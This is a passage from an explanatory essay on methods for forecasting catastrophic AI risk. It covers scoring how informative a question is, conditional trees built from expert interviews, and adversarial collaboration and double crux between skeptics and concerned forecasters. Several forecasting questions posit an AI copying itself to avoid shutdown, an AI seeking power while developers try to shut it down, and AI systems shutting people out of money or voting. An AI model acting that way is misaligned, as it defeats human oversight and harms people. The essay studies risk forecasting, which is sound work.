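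The arithmetic also shows why a forecast may depend little on a red flag. In the median skeptic's answers, the probability of warning shots followed by a catastrophe is 0.002 × 0.013, which is 2.6% of the 0.1% total. So more than 97% of the skeptic's probability of catastrophe comes from worlds without two such disasters by 2030. For A, by contrast, every catastrophe requires D to be false. A question scores high only if it asks about an event that both multiplies the risk and accounts for much of it.

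The same is true of green flags. The concerned group's median forecast would fall from 25% to 2% if experts of its own choosing agreed by 2030 that there was a theoretical solution to the alignment problem (the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend). It would fall only to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates of the risk. But the group gave the first event a 5% chance and the second a 20% chance, so the question about a solution scored lower, at 1.5% of the maximum compared with 2.4%.

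Which measure to use depends on what someone wants to do. An organisation choosing which uncertainties to research should use VOI, because research on an event that almost certainly won't happen will almost certainly end in the expected answer. Red flags are the better list for an organisation setting up a warning system. Watching for a disaster that kills 10,000 people takes almost no effort, and the benefit comes from having agreed in advance what it would mean. An analyst looking for a premise the forecast depends on would want both the removal ratio and POM, because high values of both distinguish A.

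VOI is also a weak guide to disagreements because it weights each update by the forecaster's own P(C), which may be the number that others dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore recalculated the scores with one group's updates and the other group's probabilities. With the concerned group's probabilities for the warning shots, the skeptics' median VOI rises from 0.0000005 to 0.00003, nearly sixtyfold. A skeptic who underestimates the chance of such disasters will therefore see the question as uninformative until it resolves.

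### Logarithms and tiny probabilities

Rosenberg and colleagues considered several simpler ways to score a change of mind. They chose logarithms because many participants' forecasts were close to zero, and because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

Raw VOI gives the opposite ranking. The divergence is 0.00017 for a move from 0.1% to 0.2% and 0.0015, almost nine times as much, for a move from 15% to 18%. The smaller move counts for more only after each divergence is divided by its maximum, which gives 4.9% against 0.8%. So most of the weight on small probabilities comes from the percent-of-maximum step, not the logarithm.

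The obvious alternative is the average absolute change, which is how many percentage points a person expects the answer to move their forecast. The table compares the measures, using scores calculated from the answers in each row. The fourth row shows the answers of a superforecaster in the study by McCaslin and colleagues. The question is whether by 2030 AI systems will be stopping large numbers of people from doing things such as voting, travelling or using their money.

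| Forecaster and event | P(U) | P(C) | P(U\|C) | Average change (points) | VOI | POM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: an AI copies itself and avoids shutdown | 20% | 35% | 28% | 5.6 | 0.0045 | 2.1% |
| A: premise D is false | 0.1% | 0.5% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.0023 | 68% |
| B: one of the five steps happens | 0.1% | 25% | 0.39% | 0.15 | 0.0006 | 17% |
| Superforecaster: AI systems restrict many people | 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.0009 | 25% |
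| Median skeptic answers: escalating warning shots | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 0.005 | 0.00002 | 0.5% |

Absolute change hardly separates A from B. As a share of its maximum, which is the change from learning whether U happens, it gives A's premise 99.6% and B's step 75%. Yet A would still be at 20% after learning that D is false, far from knowing whether U will happen. When U is rare, any condition C that U requires scores about 1 − P(C) on this measure, so a necessary condition with an even chance gets about 50% even if a dozen other things also have to go wrong. Squaring the changes, which corresponds to the Brier score often used in forecasting tournaments, has the opposite fault, giving A's premise 20% and B's step only 0.3%.

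The objection to the logarithmic version is that it can make shifts among tiny probabilities look important. For example, someone whose forecast is one in a million might give a 10% chance to an event that would raise it to one in a hundred thousand, and the forecast would drop to zero if the event didn't happen. That question scores about 16% of the maximum, well above Alice's 2%, although few people would act differently at either probability. The reply is that POM is supposed to show what a person's forecast depends on, however low that forecast is. The raw VOI of the same question is 0.000001, so an analyst can avoid misleading readers about the stakes by reporting both numbers.

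People are bad at stating tiny probabilities consistently, which is a harder problem. The superforecaster in the table produced most of the group's average score on that question, and that average was the highest for any question resolving in 2030. This person's answers gave the question 25% of the maximum, but two months earlier, in a round that allowed about a minute per question, they had given it 1.8%. Across all the 2030 questions, McCaslin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.03 between the scores from the two rounds. For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070 the correlation was 0.99, but one forecaster's extreme score in both rounds may account for much of it. When a low forecaster's top question depends on the difference between 0.1% and 10% given an event they have barely considered, it is worth asking them again before relying on the answer.

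### What an answer is worth to a decision

In decision analysis, "value of information" has an older and different meaning. *The Value of Information in War* credits the idea to Ronald Howard of Stanford, who in 1966 proposed valuing information by the expected gain from the better decisions it allows. In the standard example, a person with a $500 suit faces a 10% chance of heavy rain, so going out without an umbrella has an expected cost of $50.

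Suppose an umbrella costs $20. The person should buy one, since $20 is less than the $50 they would expect to lose without it. Someone who knew whether it would rain would buy only on rainy days, at an average cost of $2, so a perfect forecast is worth $18. Now suppose an imperfect forecast gives the chance of rain as either 30% (one time in six) or 6%. An umbrella is worth buying whenever the chance of rain is above 4%, so the person will buy one either way. The forecast is therefore worth nothing, even though its entropy score is about 10% of the maximum.

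The same can happen with AI risk. Suppose a government would start an expensive safety programme if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above 1%, and currently accepts the skeptics' 0.1%. A question with a 20% chance of raising the risk to 0.4%, and otherwise lowering it to 0.025%, scores about 10% of the maximum. That is about twenty times the warning shots' score on the median skeptic's answers, but neither answer would change what the government does. The warning shots could change it, because they would raise the forecast to 1.3%. For a decision-maker with a threshold, a red flag may be worth more than a question with a much higher VOI.

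Howard's measure requires someone to specify the options, costs and losses, and in a dispute about AI these are often as contested as the probabilities. One skeptic in the 2023 study wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy response. For that person, information that moved the forecast from one figure to the other would have no decision value, but it would still count as a major change of mind under the entropy score. Two people can also compute the entropy score without first agreeing on what governments should do.

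## Building a conditional tree from expert interviews

Someone has to think of questions before a score can rank them. In a project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues collected questions by asking experts which events would most change their forecasts, and they drew the answers as conditional trees.

A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network, a tool that Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s. A full network is a diagram of uncertain events, with arrows between events that bear directly on each other and a table of conditional probabilities for each event. In a tree, the events are in date order, every path ends at U, and each link has a multiplier. The links need not be causal. In a made-up example from McCaslin and colleagues, learning that someone is vaccinated halves the chance that they are infected, and then learning that they have been exposed multiplies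 it by 3.5. A starting chance of 10% would fall to 5% and then rise to 17.5%.

Several older methods resemble this one. In the Delphi method, researchers question experts separately over several rounds and show them the group's answers between rounds. In full Bayesian-network elicitation, experts help draw the whole diagram and fill in its tables, which usually takes some training in statistics. McCaslin and colleagues' interviewees learned enough in about ten minutes to build a tree.

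The idea closest to conditional trees comes from Peter Scoblic and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of McCaslin's co-authors. They proposed writing groups of related questions whose answers would show early on which of several imagined futures was coming. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes a similar procedure developed by the company Cultivate Labs. An analyst splits a broad issue into its drivers, then looks for measurable signals of each driver and turns them into forecasting questions. Managers and subject experts later judge how the forecasts fit together. In a conditional tree, the person who names a signal also has to say how far it would move their forecast.

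### The interview

Each one-to-one interview lasted about an hour. After a short introduction, the interviewee estimated P(U), here the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and often named the main factors raising or lowering it. There was a $1,000 prize for anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

The researchers had planned to ask about 2030, 2050 and 2070. These dates worked badly for people who expected rapid progress, so the interviewers began to let each person propose their own. For the first date, the interviewee spent five to ten minutes listing events that they thought were at least 10% likely to happen by then and that would greatly raise their forecast. The interviewer read the list back, and the interviewee chose the best event or joined several with "and" or "or". The interviewee then added detail and gave P(U|C), their forecast given that event.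 They repeated these steps for the second and third dates, so by default each interview traced one path of increasingly strong signs of danger.

The interviewers mostly advise others to interfere as little as possible, for example by leaving silences for the interviewee to fill and never suggesting a description that the interviewee has not offered. They wished they had asked for P(C), because nobody can calculate a question's value of information without it. They also report that interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events when likelier but duller ones might have been more useful. A few interviewees, mostly older professors, would not keep to the format, and the team sometimes could not turn their answers into questions.

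### Operationalization as a craft

Interviews produce phrases that no one could settle in 2030, such as "major progress in interpretability". A team of eight turned these phrases into questions. One writer drafted several versions of each, the others commented, and the interviewer had the final say. They compared the drafts on how fully and concisely each one captured the interviewee's meaning. They also checked whether a harmless event could produce a yes or an alarming one could fail to, whether anyone could settle the question in practice, and how much effort it would take to forecast. The writers sometimes moved a threshold or dropped a condition because the answer would otherwise have been too predictable to be informative.

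One expert imagined a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of control over some administrative part of their lives and the response is inadequate. In the finished question, the answer is yes if any of five things happens in some country by 2030:

- AI systems keep at least 1% of the population from their money for a year, or freeze assets worth 0.5% of GDP for as long.
- They stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from voting in a national election.
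- They restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months.
- They restrict internet access for more than 10% of the population for three months.
- They legally bar more than 5% of citizens from certain housing or jobs for a year.

The writers set these thresholds with ordinary levels in mind, noting, for example, that criminal convictions already keep about 2.5% of voting-age Americans from voting. But the question no longer requires an inadequate response. It would resolve yes even if the government discovered the frozen accounts after a year, compensated everyone and banned the software.

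Other prompts needed a judge or a proxy. For "advanced, planning, strategically-aware AI", a phrase from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's work on AI risk, the writers asked whether Carlsmith would be at least 90% confident by 2030 that such a system existed. To measure political attention to AI safety, they compared how often members of the US Congress mention it with how often they mentioned Covid in 2021. Relying on a person's judgment keeps the meaning but leaves that person to resolve some of the vagueness later. Mentions are easy to count, but a busy debate about AI safety could be mostly empty talk.

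### What the ratings showed

The 24 interviews, 21 with experts and three with superforecasters, produced 75 questions. Rating them all at 20 minutes each would have taken 25 hours per person. Instead, eight superforecasters (one without the official title but with a comparable record) spent no more than a minute on each question in a first pass. The researchers chose 11 questions for a longer survey, including two drawn at random from the bottom half of the rankings, and later added two more. The same eight spent about 20 minutes on each. They also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and the prediction-market site Manifold for comparison.

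Nine of the 13 tree questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the tree questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions, measured by percent of maximum (p = .025). Among those resolving between 2040 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

Without the one superforecaster who gave the top 2030 question most of its score, that question would average about 0.5%, and the 2030 tree questions would be about six times as informative as the platform questions. Some of the tree questions' advantage may also come from the first pass, which the platform questions did not go through. The two questions drawn from the bottom half scored 0.02% and 0.26%, while the platform questions averaged 0.12%. But the first pass filtered the 2030 questions poorly. The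 question about deep learning revenue scored zero on every superforecaster's one-minute answers, then came second in the long survey. A random sample of tree questions would have shown how much the screening mattered.

The platform questions were also a weak comparison, since users had picked them for being interesting to forecast. Two of them scored 0.00%: whether a language model would beat a leading grandmaster at chess, and whether AI could generate a good full-length film.

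The researchers also surveyed 11 experts, each of whom rated three or six questions. Their average P(U) was 17%, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters. The table gives the average percent of maximum in each group.

| Question, in brief | Date | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or work | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
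| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens are possible and will be cheap to make | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI spending is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
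| Best platform question: OpenAI announces that it has solved the core of superintelligence alignment | 2027 | 0.28% | not asked |

The top question has three conditions. AI systems must cause more than a million deaths within a year. A panel of experts must find that no human in control intended the deaths. Within two years, a panel must judge that the world's response has reduced the chance of a similar incident over the next three years by less than 10%.

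Superforecasters tended to learn the most from questions about concrete harm, and experts from questions about whether AI was aligned. Experts also learned far more from questions about 2040 and later than from those about 2030 (5.9% versus 0.63% on average, p = .043), while the superforecasters' averages were nearly the same for both periods. These patterns come from 19 people, and none of the differences between individual questions was significant within either group, so the order of the rows could easily change in a larger study.

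The two groups would update in opposite directions on the question about aligned AGI. A yes would multiply the experts' forecasts by 1.5 on average and the superforecasters' by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI in 2070 as a sign that there was no AGI at all. Anyone whose forecast depends on slow progress would read it that way, so the direction of the update is more informative about the forecast than the size of the update.

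Building a tree takes more than a separate score for each event, because the events may overlap. Four yes-or-no events have 16 combinations, and a complete tree needs the probability of each combination and a forecast of U given that combination. Seven of the superforecasters filled in all 16 for four of the top questions, and the survey form showed them the P(U) that their answers implied. By then their average forecast had risen from 0.25% to 0.94%, because one had moved from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%. Events since the first survey, or the exercise itself, may have changed their forecasts. Their average would rise 10.7-fold if all four alarming events happened and fall to about 0.3%, slightly above the previous year's average, if none did.

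### Why these trees explain little about low forecasts

McCaslin and colleagues wanted interviewees with every combination of short or long timelines and high or low risk estimates. They found their experts through recommendations from funders and acquaintances. Of the 21, 13 put the probability of extinction above 10% and only one put it below 1%. The researchers added the three superforecasters, whose estimates were all below 10%, to include some low forecasts.

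The eight skeptical superforecasters were therefore mostly rating warning signs proposed by worried people. Their scores show which signs would change a skeptic's forecast, which is useful for designing a warning system, but show much less about why the skeptics' forecasts are low. The best question would remove about 6% of a superforecaster's uncertainty on average, compared with 68% for forecaster A's premise D. Either these superforecasters had no premise like D that could be tested by 2070, or nobody had written the question that would test it.

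The interview format also made such a question unlikely. Interviewers asked for reassuring events mainly when someone's forecast was already very high, so the events that would lower a forecast came mainly from the people who were most worried. The 10% rule discourages far-fetched scenarios, but it affects low forecasters much more than high ones. By the coherence limit, a person at 0.1% could name only events that would leave their forecast at 1% or less, while a person at 17% could name one that would make extinction certain. Forecaster A, who gives D a 0.5% chance of being false, would have had to leave out the one event that matters. The rule was looser for later events, which needed to be 10% likely only if the earlier ones had happened. Two such events together still have at least a 1% chance, so A could have reached the failure of D only at the third date, after thinking of the events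 leading up to it.

### A tree that starts from the skeptic's defeater

An interviewer could build the tree by asking a skeptic why their forecast is so low. Suppose a skeptic who forecasts 0.1% explains that if AI begins to do serious damage, governments and companies will act before the damage gets worse. The defeater here is a timely response by institutions.

The first event should be one that tests the response, such as an AI accident that kills at least 1,000 people by 2035. The second event is the response. The interviewer might reuse the expert panel from the question about a million deaths and ask whether, within two years of the accident, the panel judges that the response has at least halved the chance of another such accident. Counting new laws would be simpler, but it would give a false yes if a law went unenforced and a false no if companies quietly made a technical fix.

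Suppose the skeptic thinks the accident is 10% likely and, if it happens, is 95% sure of a timely response. These invented answers complete the tree:

| Path | Chance of path | P(U) on that path | Contribution to P(U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident, then no timely response | 0.5% | 10% | 0.050% |
| Accident, then a timely response | 9.5% | 0.1% | 0.0095% |
| No accident by 2035 | 90% | 0.045% | 0.0405% |
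| Total | 100% | | 0.1% |

An accident would raise the skeptic's forecast about sixfold, to 0.6%, before anyone knew how institutions would respond. Asking only about the accident scores 9% of the maximum, and also asking about the response raises the score to 25%. Under the 10% rule, an interviewee could have named the accident but not the failed response, which has only a 5% chance even after an accident. If the skeptic came to think that institutions would never respond in time, and changed no other estimate, the forecast would rise tenfold, to about 1%.

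The tree also shows that about 40% of the risk is on the path without an accident, where institutions have nothing to respond to. The skeptic did not mention this. A timely response is therefore not a common-mode defeater, and the interviewer should next ask why the skeptic thinks a catastrophe without an earlier accident is so improbable. The skeptic might say that dangerous systems will fail in small ways first. That is a separate premise about AI, and the skeptic's confidence in governments may depend on it.

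A worried person could put different numbers on the same tree. Suppose their forecast for U is 25%, and they think the accident is 25% likely and a timely response to it 80% likely. They put U at 10% after a timely response, 40% after a failed one and 28% if there is no accident. An accident would lower this person's forecast to 16%, because it would probably lead to a timely response.

In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, a reader asked why experts expected an AI system that shut people out of voting or banking to raise the risk, when such a shock might spur governments to act. The institute replied that only four to six experts had rated each question, that this kind of incident might not provoke a useful reaction, and that the concerned group in its 2023 study had expected deadlier incidents to lower the risk. The result would be easier to interpret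 if the question had kept the inadequate response from the original prompt, or if forecasters had rated the response as a separate event.

### Each forecaster's own variables

In the interviews, each person chose their own events, but in the surveys everyone rated the same list. Molly argues that a shared list can miss the disagreement because people build their view of the world from different basic concepts, which she calls primitives. In her example, Arjun thinks in terms of institutional competence, a single quality that shows in every crisis, while Bernice thinks separately about how well the government would handle crisis A and crisis B.

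Suppose Bernice and Arjun both give the government a 5% chance of failing in each crisis, and a catastrophe requires it to fail in both. Bernice treats the crises as independent, so for her the chance of two failures is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Arjun thinks there is a 5% chance that the government is incompetent and will fail every time, so for him the chance of two failures is 5%, twenty times as high. They would give identical answers to a survey that asked about the crises one at a time, so an interviewer would have to ask how each would forecast crisis B after a failure in crisis A. Bernice would still say 5%, and Arjun would say 100%.

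Molly proposes that each person build a tree from their own concepts and then forecast on the other's. They can see whether they disagree about how likely the events are, how much each event matters, or how closely the events are linked. Each might also find an event in the other's tree they had never considered and add it to their own. She expects this to be easier than starting from nothing, since correcting a flawed model is easier than producing one.

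This approach suits the problem of low forecasts, because a skeptic's tree would start from the skeptic's own reasons. But scores from different trees are hard to pool, since an analyst can't average eight people's answers to eight different questions. Some concepts, such as institutional competence, are also hard to operationalize. The only trial Molly reports, the small 2023 tournament, did not test whether swapping trees helps people find where they disagree.

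### Cheaper versions

McCaslin and colleagues consider the labour the method's main drawback. Experts were happy to be interviewed but much less keen to rate questions, so each expert score is based on few answers. The researchers recommend shorter trees and writing only one or two questions per interview. Dropping the third date would save 10 to 15 minutes.

Public platforms offer a way to collect ratings without a survey. In August 2024 McCaslin and colleagues opened a series on Metaculus with the extinction question, four of the most informative indicators and four conditional pairs that link each indicator to extinction. Anyone can answer the questions that the eight superforecasters answered, and a larger crowd would make the averages less dependent on any one person. The researchers worried that questions this long and technical would be less fun to forecast and so attract fewer people.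 The series also starts from questions that had already survived the ratings, so it cannot reveal a premise that the interviews missed.

Language models can do much of the question writing. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produced 1,499 questions in the autumn of 2025. AI agents with web access read 2,500 news articles and company forecasts and drafted 14,073 questions. Other agents checked whether each draft was worth forecasting, unambiguous and possible to settle, and the system kept only those with top marks on all three. An expert resolved a random 100 of the finished questions and found three that should be annulled. The paper estimates an annulment rate of about 4%, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, although the margin of error is 1% to 8%.

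They also tested whether breaking a question into parts improves forecasts. For 500 of the questions, an agent wrote three to five subquestions. One model researched and forecast each subquestion, and then another answered the main question. The average Brier score (the squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better) fell from 0.141 to 0.132. The improvement appeared in 94% of resampled data sets. But using subquestions also involved more research, which may explain the gain.

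All of these questions resolved within about three months, and the researchers leave conditional questions for future work. Their checks establish whether a question can be resolved, which was the job of McCaslin's eight writers, but no agent checks whether the answer would change anyone's forecast of a distant event. A sensible division of labour would be for people to supply the premise and models to draft and test the wording.

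Bosse and colleagues found incidentally that when a large institution had announced that it intended to do something, questions about whether it would do so within the next three months almost always resolved no. This is relevant to the skeptic who relies on a timely response, but it does not refute them, because routine policy is slower than a reaction to a disaster. Questions about how quickly governments act after smaller accidents could resolve within a year or two, and would test the skeptic's premise long before 2035.

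## Adversarial collaboration and double crux

After a skeptic and a worried forecaster swap question trees, they know where their forecasts differ, but they still have to decide what evidence would change those forecasts. Psychologists decide this in advance through adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a test together.

Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist and Nobel laureate in economics, did much to popularize adversarial collaboration. According to American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025), he complained in a 2003 personal history that scientists who argue without structure or standards are needlessly bitter and achieve little.

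### From the Linda problem to reputational bets

*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) applied adversarial collaboration to a dispute about the Linda problem. Linda is an imaginary woman whose description makes her sound like a feminist. Many people judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which can't be true because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

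Kahneman and Amos Tversky had treated this "conjunction effect" as an error of reasoning. Ralph Hertwig claimed that it disappears when the question asks about frequencies, such as how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers. He also thought some people had read "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone in either group, so he proposed the clearer wordings "and are" and "who are". Kahneman disagreed about what the new wordings would do, so the two agreed on experiments, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They still interpreted the results differently afterward.

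Twenty years later, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the test with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021). They found the conjunction effect for Linda and no support for the idea that ambiguous wording explained it. But they found no effect for a second character, James, so even a test that both sides designed can give a result that depends on its materials. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

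The 2001 paper presented the method as new. Edwin Locke then pointed out that he had taken part in a similar collaboration with two "antagonists", Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who disagreed about participation in goal setting. An *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged this.

Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock have since promoted adversarial collaboration through a project at the University of Pennsylvania. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock and colleagues (2023) propose that rival schools of thought negotiate "Bayesian reputational bets". In the simplest version, each school states how likely it thinks a result is. If the result occurs, the odds that one school is right rather than the other are multiplied by the ratio of their probabilities.

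The forecasts of autonomous replication by 2030 show how such a bet could work. After an hour's thought, the skeptics' median probability was 1% and the concerned group's was 25%. If we treat these as the predictions of two schools, a yes would multiply the odds for the concerned school by 25, and a no would multiply the odds for the skeptics by 0.99/0.75, or 1.32. An observer who started at 50% would give the concerned school 96% after a yes and 43% after a no. The skeptics would therefore gain little credibility by winning the bet and lose a lot by losing it, as people who call an event very unlikely usually do. Neither outcome would directly show who is right about 2100.

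Tetlock and colleagues also want "Lakatosian scorecards" to encourage the losers to honour their bets. The name comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who distinguished theories that keep predicting new facts from theories whose defenders only explain away failures.

### What each rule is for

In the usual protocol, according to Rosenberg and colleagues, each side first shows that it can describe the other's view fairly. Both then agree on which data would move each side towards the other. A neutral umpire often enforces this.

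A fair description matters because people cannot design a good test of a view they misunderstand. The advance agreement matters because people can explain away almost any result once they have seen it. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports on 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations, who were surveyed or interviewed. One participant described the written agreements made at the start "almost as a contract". The neutral arbiters had paused heated meetings and moved the two sides into separate email threads. One arbiter chose not to learn the experimental conditions until she had analysed the data and written up the results. Most participants reported little or no conflict, possibly because the arbiters dealt with it early.

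The hardest rule to follow is agreeing on what evidence would change each side's mind. For *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (2025), Bowes, Clark and colleagues brought together psychologists who disagreed about whether conservatives are more rigid than liberals, both are about equally rigid, or people at the political extremes are more rigid than others. They listed 44 measures of rigidity that researchers had used and dropped any that even one of them considered flawed. The only measure left was how far people change their beliefs in response to evidence. They then tested political statements on 2,012 people to find pairs that did not favour either side.

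In the two main studies, 6,181 people rated the accuracy of political statements, read evidence supporting them and rated them again. In the second study, conservatives moved an average of 12.8 points towards the evidence and liberals 14.7, out of a possible 100. Extremists on both sides moved slightly less than moderates.

Everyone on the team agreed on the size and direction of these effects, but they had deliberately not decided beforehand how large a difference would have to be to matter. Bowes and colleagues expect supporters of each theory to see the results as reasonably strong support for their own. The collaboration made progress by settling how to measure rigidity and how big the difference is, but it did not establish what would change anyone's mind.

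In *Students' motives for restricting academic freedom*, scholars who disagreed about why students want to restrict speech on campus set a threshold before seeing the data. The side that suspected discrimination against conservative views named 20% support for restrictions as a problematic level, and admitted that the figure was somewhat arbitrary. An arbitrary threshold is still useful if people choose it early, because nobody can move it afterwards to suit the result.

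Requiring every side to make a prediction can make a test less informative. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that a test on which all theories have a prediction may concern only a peripheral part of the dispute. Some theories also need extra assumptions to make a prediction, so their supporters have low confidence in it and its failure counts little against the theory. People who disagree about AI in 2100 face the same trade-off when they look for questions that will resolve by 2030.

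### Double crux, step by step

Double crux is an informal method for two people who disagree and have no referee. The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, developed it, and Duncan Sabien, who worked there, published a description in 2016. A crux is a premise that a person's conclusion depends on, so they would change their mind about the conclusion if they stopped believing the premise. In a double crux, one person's conclusion depends on the premise being true and the other's depends on it being false.

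Suppose Ana and Ben are arguing about cars in their town.

1. They make the disagreement concrete. Ana wants the council to close Mill Street to cars on Saturdays next year, and Ben does not.
2. Each lists their reasons and asks of each one, "If this turned out to be false, would I change my mind?" Ana mentions noise, but she would want the closure even if the street stayed noisy, so noise is not a crux. She would drop the plan if the shops lost trade.
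3. They compare lists. Ben's main objection is that the shops would lose trade, and he would support the closure if they would not. The effect on trade is a double crux.
4. Each imagines learning that they were wrong about it. If Ben notices that he would still object because he parks on Mill Street, they go back to the second step.
5. They look for evidence, such as the shops' takings on a few trial Saturdays. If they disagree about what would count as evidence, they repeat the method on that question.

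Many pairs of people have no such premise. Suppose Ben has three objections, any one of which would be enough for him to oppose the plan: the shops would lose trade, ambulances would be slower, and the barriers would be too expensive. Ana thinks all three are mistaken, but she would give up the plan if even one proved right. Each objection is then a crux for Ana but not for Ben, because refuting one leaves him with two. The only crux they share is "at least one of the objections is right", which restates their disagreement. A trial would end the argument if the shops lost trade, but if they didn't, Ben would still oppose the plan.

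Forecasts work the same way. Suppose a worried person puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, thinks there is a 90% chance that someone will build a dangerously powerful AI before 2100, and sees no risk otherwise. If this person and Forecaster A both became certain that someone would build one, the worried person's forecast would rise to about 28% and A's would rise from 0.1% to 20%. If they became certain that nobody would, both forecasts would fall to zero. So A and the worried person have a double crux. Forecaster B thinks catastrophe needs five separate steps, and B's forecast would also fall to zero if B were certain that nobody would build one. But if B and the worried person were certain that someone would, B's forecast would rise only to 0.39%, and the gap between them would widen slightly.

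Double crux also suits yes-or-no decisions better than probabilities. A person's forecast can depend on a dozen premises that each move it a little, and none of them would be a crux by the strict definition. Forecasting researchers therefore use the looser sense, in which a crux is a question whose answer is expected to change someone's forecast.

### Eight weeks in 2023

The Forecasting Research Institute's study of April and May 2023 combined the two methods. Rosenberg and colleagues chose the 11 skeptics from participants in the 2022 tournament who had put the risk of human extinction from AI below 1%, given good reasons and seemed collaborative. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in a relevant field. For the concerned group, the researchers wanted people who would put the risk above 10%. They started with recommendations from Open Philanthropy staff, then searched more widely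 for AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists.

The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. Part of the difference came from extra reading for the skeptics, including a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. Most skeptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. The design was therefore better at testing whether the case for concern would raise low forecasts than whether the case for skepticism would lower high ones.

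Every two weeks, each participant had a one-hour video call with someone from the other group. They summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes together, as in double crux, but usually with a moderator who asked follow-up questions. The institute's staff moderated about 35 of these calls. Most of the discussion took place on an online forum, where moderators intervened a few times when it turned combative.

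The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks the researchers turned roughly 11 of the most promising into questions for quick forecasts, 33 in all, and developed the best of these into the four in-depth questions. More than 200 ideas never received a forecast. A strong crux could easily be among them, because the researchers relied on their own sense of what looked promising, and the one-minute ratings in the study of conditional trees showed how unreliable quick screening can be.

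The main difference from Kahneman's version is that nobody could run the test during the study. He and Hertwig could collect data as soon as they had agreed on a design, but the skeptics and the concerned group mostly chose questions that would resolve by 2030, so they had only arguments and the news to go on.

### How far the two groups moved

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
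|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, and nearly all of the change came from the concerned group. The ratio between the medians fell from 250 to 167. The skeptics' median rose but their mean fell, so it is unclear whether they became more worried as a group. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one raised a forecast only to correct a typing error.

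In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited policy news. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, governments and the public paid more attention to AI than these participants had expected. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had shifted some probability from extinction to a takeover by AI, and one gave no reason.

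News and argument can overlap, though. One of the three who cited policy moved from 21% to 18%, explaining that regulation had hardly featured in their original model and they had now thought about it more deeply. A discussion with skeptics might well prompt that. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a comparison group that made forecasts at the start and end of the same two months without joining the discussions.

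A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought the lack of movement counted against the concerned group. The reader argued that if a long argument fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records, it is probably not strong enough to overcome the general unreliability of long arguments about the future. The reader also thought AI safety researchers had more to lose by changing their minds, since they may be among the most important people in history if they are right. Another reader had in effect already replied that anyone who predicts a break with the historical record has to offer more theory than someone who expects the pattern to continue. The first reader's point depends on whether skill at short-term forecasting carries over to forecasts about 2100, which the 2022 tournament has not yet shown.

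Small changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations. Isch and colleagues found that about 34% of their scholars reported some change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Nobody reported that the results favoured the other side more than their own, and five complained that their opponent had not moved far enough. Even so, 27 of the 29 said they would do it again. The survey covered only people who had finished or nearly finished a project, so it probably makes the method look better than it is. It also relies on self-reported belief change, whereas the institute recorded forecasts before and after.

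The two sides did come closer together in a more recent case, described in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). People were known to overestimate the share of minority faces in a group of pictures. The researchers disagreed about whether people overestimate it even more when the faces belong to a minority in their own community. Language models extracted the competing claims, identified the central disagreements and drafted experiments. The researchers refined these into two preregistered studies, which found that people did overestimate more in that case. After both sides had seen the data, their confidence in the key hypotheses converged.

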